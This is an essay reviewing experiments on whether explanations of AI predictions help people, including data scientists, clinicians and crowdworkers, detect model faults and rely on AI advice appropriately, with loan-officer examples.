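Data scientists build the models, so they should be better than loan officers at reading explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists can use explanation tools to find faults. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted such problems in 1994 US census records. For example, among people who earned more than $50,000, they changed a tenth of the ages to 38, the average, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. A model trained on these records predicted unusually high incomes for 38-year-olds.

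Eleven people from a large technology company each received the data, a trained model, an explanation tool and a printed tutorial. Five used SHAP. Six used the interpretable model from Microsoft's InterpretML toolkit. The researchers asked questions that pointed towards the faults and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Even so, participants noticed only about two and a half of the six problems on average:

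| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit a model used today | 10 |
| Explanations of 20 errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Too many people are 38 years old | 4 |
| The data record education twice, which splits its importance | 3 |
| The categories for working hours are arbitrary | 3 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 |

Nearly everyone noticed the age of the data, which requires no explanation tool. Participants did much worse on the faults they could have seen in the charts, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. The study shows that people can have the relevant chart in front of them and explain the fault away. It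 can't show that the tools made people worse at finding faults, because nobody worked without one.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. Some participants saw the real explanations, while others saw versions where the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. Fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores in a local explanation represented, and about half did not understand the charts at all.

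The scrambled charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were paying some attention to the content. But the scrambling did not significantly change their ratings of whether the model was ready to deploy. About two-thirds of all participants gave a favourable rating. Participants who relied on the model's test accuracy of about 90% had some reason to ignore a strange chart. Still, every version of the model was trained on data with planted faults, and people who had more experience or read the charts more accurately were less willing to deploy it.

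The interpretable model did better than SHAP in this survey. People read its charts more accurately and with less effort, and were more suspicious of the scrambled versions. This supports Rudin's case for interpretable models, but the two tools explained different models, and five of the paper's six authors worked at Microsoft, which makes InterpretML.

Other tests of the common tools have been discouraging. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. For *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 46 people studied LIME or SHAP explanations and answered questions about them. Thirty-six said they had not learned enough to apply the explanations to a new case, and the other ten could not use them. SHAP's explanations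 of misclassified cases, which should be the most useful for finding faults, further confused six participants.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues in which 25 of 27 students worked out that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow. That fault may have been easier to notice because snow is obviously not part of a wolf. A high income at age 38 seems strange only to someone who asks why it isn't also high at 37 and 39, and it is easy to invent a reason, such as that people reach their best-paid years around then.

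### Why a correlation with trust is not enough

Most research on explanations and trust studies the people who use a system, not those who build it. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. The abstract calls this "moderate", but on the paper's own scale, correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 are weak. Squaring 0.19 gives roughly 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust.

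The average also combines very different results. About 78% of the variation between the studies reflects real differences rather than chance, so explanations may raise trust considerably in one setting and not at all in another. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which people tried an app that calculated their carbon footprint. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation mattered little to them. They trusted the app mainly because they believed researchers had built it, not a company looking for profit.

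Even a strong correlation would not show that the trust was justified, because it would not show whether trust depended on the quality of the system. Suppose that researchers tested explanations of ten good models and ten bad ones. If the explanations raised trust in all twenty, the correlation would be positive, but half of the added trust would be mistaken. Ideal explanations would raise trust in the good models and lower it in the bad ones. If those changes were equal in size, the average effect would be zero, and a meta-analysis that averaged over all the models could not distinguish these explanations from useless ones.

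Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires. Someone who likes a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly, so the two ratings can correlate even if the explanations had no effect on trust.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, demonstrate how little people's ratings can reveal about an explanation. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age at which to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. Waiting longer brings higher monthly payments but fewer of them. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. One group saw nothing more, one also received "actionable" explanations with the reason for the answer, and one received empty ones. For a person who should wait until 70, the two explanations were:

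- *Actionable:* the person has a long lifespan and should therefore claim later, to increase the monthly payments.
- *Empty:* claiming at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run.

Participants then chose ages for ten new cases without help. People who had seen actionable explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 2.87 for those who had seen none and 3.05 for those who had seen empty ones. The actionable group clearly did better than the empty group. Its advantage over the group without explanations was less certain, because the difference was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned but not for the size of their errors. People learned nothing measurable from the empty explanations, but they were as satisfied with the AI agent as those who had seen actionable ones.

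The experiment measured learning and satisfaction, not trust or reliance, and the answers people saw during practice were always right. It still shows why a bank should not judge its explanations by asking officers whether they like them. Participants' satisfaction with the agent had no detectable relationship with their test scores. Other ratings, such as how much the explanations had helped, did rise with scores.

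Eiband and colleagues had already found in small groups that empty explanations could raise trust. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which such explanations made people agree more often with an AI classifier. However, participants who received empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who received none.

### Explanations of wrong advice

The table of 100 loan applications follows a pattern that researchers have seen in practice. In an early experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared simple and complex models and let some participants see how the model worked. According to Kaur and colleagues' summary, people found it easier to predict what a model with few inputs would do, but neither simplicity nor transparency changed how willing they were to follow it. Too much detail could also overload them with information and lead them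 to follow the model when it was wrong. An interpretable model is faithful by construction, but its users may still miss its mistakes.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested post-hoc explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, such as deciding whether a review was positive, so that each had a chance to correct the other. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Instead, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

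Those participants were members of the public, who might have lacked the knowledge to spot a bad explanation. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, tested hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

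With the standard model and its explanations, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than without AI. This gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. With the biased model, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and explanations did not prevent the harm.

This experiment comes close to the test for justified trust because it varied both the quality of the model and the presence of an explanation. If the explanations had given clinicians good grounds for trust, clinicians who saw them should have rejected the biased model's advice. The experiment measured diagnostic accuracy rather than trust, but a hospital would care more about accuracy.

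In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour concludes that researchers still have a lot to do to develop explanations that clinicians can understand. Clearer explanations would help more if the clinicians had studied the existing ones and misread them than if they had looked at them only briefly.

### Making it cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people might not study an explanation because they weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem alone, it is not worth reading and won't reduce over-reliance.

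They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. Solving a hard maze takes time, but checking a drawn route is quick because a wrong one runs into a wall. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze. Over-reliance also depended on how difficult the explanation was and on the reward for a correct answer. As an everyday example of how the benefit matters, Raees and Papangelis say that people are more careful with AI advice when it could save them from sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

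This theory can reconcile many of the conflicting results, because most explanations of a prediction don't make it easy to check. Suppose an officer reads that low income raised an applicant's predicted risk by 20 percentage points. The officer can't check this against the right answer, because nobody will know for years whether the applicant would have repaid. But if the explanation is that the applicant already owes £20,000, the officer can open the credit file and check the figure within a minute. This kind of explanation helps the officer catch only mistakes in the data.

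However, a maze is an unusually favourable case because it has one correct answer that anyone can recognise, and a drawn route fully proves that answer. Few business decisions come with explanations that prove them correct.

Providing source documents is a more realistic way to make checking easier. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims to fact-check, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. A language model labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of these verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents the model had used, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

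One group saw no explanation beyond the verdict and its certainty. The second also read reasons for the verdict, and the third read reasons why the AI was more or less certain:

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 37.3 | 36.6 | 39.3 |
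| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

In every group, people used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, so their reliance depended on the quality of the advice. But the explanations did not significantly change how often they used either kind. Participants who received explanations still rated them as helpful.

People said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence is important for judging an AI's output. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that documents reduce over-reliance, because every group had them. A fourth group without documents would have shown whether people follow more wrong verdicts when they don't have them.

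As the last row of the table shows, people who had an explanation were less likely to open all the documents, presumably because they treated the explanation as a summary. This did no measurable harm here, but if an explanation left out the document that contradicted the verdict, a reader who relied on it would miss that evidence.

The documents also have to be easy to reach. Almost all participants opened at least some of them, whereas people in earlier studies clicked only 10 to 28% of links to outside sources. Users may therefore scrutinize a bank assistant's answer more if it shows the relevant paragraph of the lending policy beside the answer than if it links to a 90-page file.

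An early version of the experiment asked people whether the claim itself was true. The first testers read the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a five-minute limit to turn attention back to the AI. These changes were reasonable for a study of AI advice, but the testers' behavior shows that people with good evidence and enough time may not need the advice.

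The paper reports that participants who trusted the AI more used its explanations more and its evidence less. It is unclear which caused which. The paper also reports that trust correlated positively with following the AI across all participants, but negatively within each of the three groups. Since the groups followed the AI at very similar rates, one of these correlations is probably an error.

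### Explanations that adapt to the user's trust

If some people trust a system too much and others too little, one explanation may not suit both. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore changed the explanation according to how much the user trusted the AI at that moment. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems in the same way:

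1. Decide alone.
2. See the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence.
3. Make a final decision.
4. Learn the right answer, and rate trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The researchers simulated the AI, so they could control how often it was right. They looked mainly at cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's recommendation. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

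The researchers then tried two kinds of text. When trust was below 5, the AI gave a few sentences supporting its recommendation. When trust was above 8, it gave one or two reasons why the recommendation might be wrong, for example that another disease could cause the same symptoms. Supporting explanations reduced under-reliance at moments of low trust by 13 to 31%, depending on the task, and counter-explanations reduced over-reliance at moments of high trust by 10 to 23%. Both also made final decisions at those moments more accurate.

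Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate overall, and always showing counter-explanations helped less than showing them only when trust was high. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people lose faith in supporting explanations after many turn out to be misleading, and stop reading counter-explanations closely if they see one every time. If so, a bank that attaches an explanation to every score may be making its explanations less effective.

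Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In a separate test without explanations, a ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

The method has practical limits. People must report their trust after every decision, because the researchers could not estimate it accurately from behaviour alone. They must also learn the right answer immediately so that their trust can respond to the AI's record, but a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a decision was right.

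A company might also adopt only the supporting explanations, shown when users doubt a recommendation, because these would increase use of the product while counter-explanations would reduce it. The system shows the supporting text whether or not the recommendation is right, since it can't detect which recommendations are wrong. If the model is bad, using supporting explanations alone would reduce distrust that users had good reason to feel.

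### Conditions that help

The experiments suggest that explanations are most likely to improve decisions when people can check them, have a reason to make the effort, and know enough to recognise a mistake. The maze experiments met these conditions almost perfectly. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had the knowledge, but an explanation of a biased prediction apparently did not make the bias easy enough for them to detect.

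Changing how people work may matter more than the choice of explanation method. In Raees and Papangelis's summary, the approaches with positive results included asking for a second opinion and *cognitive forcing*, which makes people stop and think, for instance by having them decide before they see the AI's answer. Explanations based on input scores or similar examples had no clear effect on appropriate reliance, nor did showing the AI's uncertainty. Each finding rests on only a few experiments, so a good explanation based on input scores might still help in a suitable task.

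How researchers measure reliance also affects which methods appear to work. Thirteen of the 22 experiments in the review measured over-reliance in the simple sense used here, but only eight measured under-reliance that way. An explanation that made people ignore the AI completely would reduce over-reliance to zero, but the officer in the loan example would also reject all 80 right recommendations. Twenty of the experiments also collected subjective ratings, but Raees and Papangelis warn that high trust or confidence doesn't show that a person relies on the AI appropriately.

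### Paid participants and loan officers

The 22 experiments in the review relied mostly on novices, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. The four experiments below, none of which is among those 22, used small rewards and AI systems with very different error rates:

| Experiment | People | Reward | How often the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
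| Kaur and colleagues' survey | 197 with machine learning experience | $20 gift card | About 90%, on data with planted faults |
| Shymanski and colleagues | 189 members of the public | Payment plus a bonus for accurate answers | Always, during practice |
| Warren and colleagues | 208 crowdworkers | £4.50 | 50% |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Members of the public and doctors | $1 or $2, plus $0.10 per correct final decision | 64% or 71% |

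Participants who earn only ten cents for a correct diagnosis have almost nothing to lose if the AI fails, so Jacovi and colleagues would doubt that such experiments measure trust at all. A loan officer who approves a borrower who then defaults may have to explain the decision to a manager. This could make the officer check the AI's advice more carefully than a crowdworker would, as the cost-benefit theory predicts. It could also make the officer follow the AI, if the bank blames staff more for overruling a score than for accepting it.

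Other differences probably make laboratory results better than a company would get. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people could form their own opinion before they saw the advice, while an officer with a long queue may look at the score first. Participants also see many errors in a short time, and when half of the verdicts are wrong, they soon learn to be careful. An officer whose model is wrong once in 20 cases gets much less practice at spotting mistakes and may stop looking for them.

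Recruiting professionals removes only some of these differences. Srinivasan and Thomason recruited doctors through an online platform and discarded the results of participants who did little better than random guessing, because they might have lied about their qualifications. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study read about patients instead of examining them, and their decisions did not affect any patient's care. Their failure to notice that the model was biased is still a warning for hospitals, but the size of the effect could be quite different on a ward.

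A bank could test its own officers on old applications and include some recommendations that it knows to be wrong. The test would use the right staff, the right data and realistic explanations. But the bank usually has repayment outcomes only for applicants it approved, so it would learn much more about mistaken approvals than mistaken refusals.
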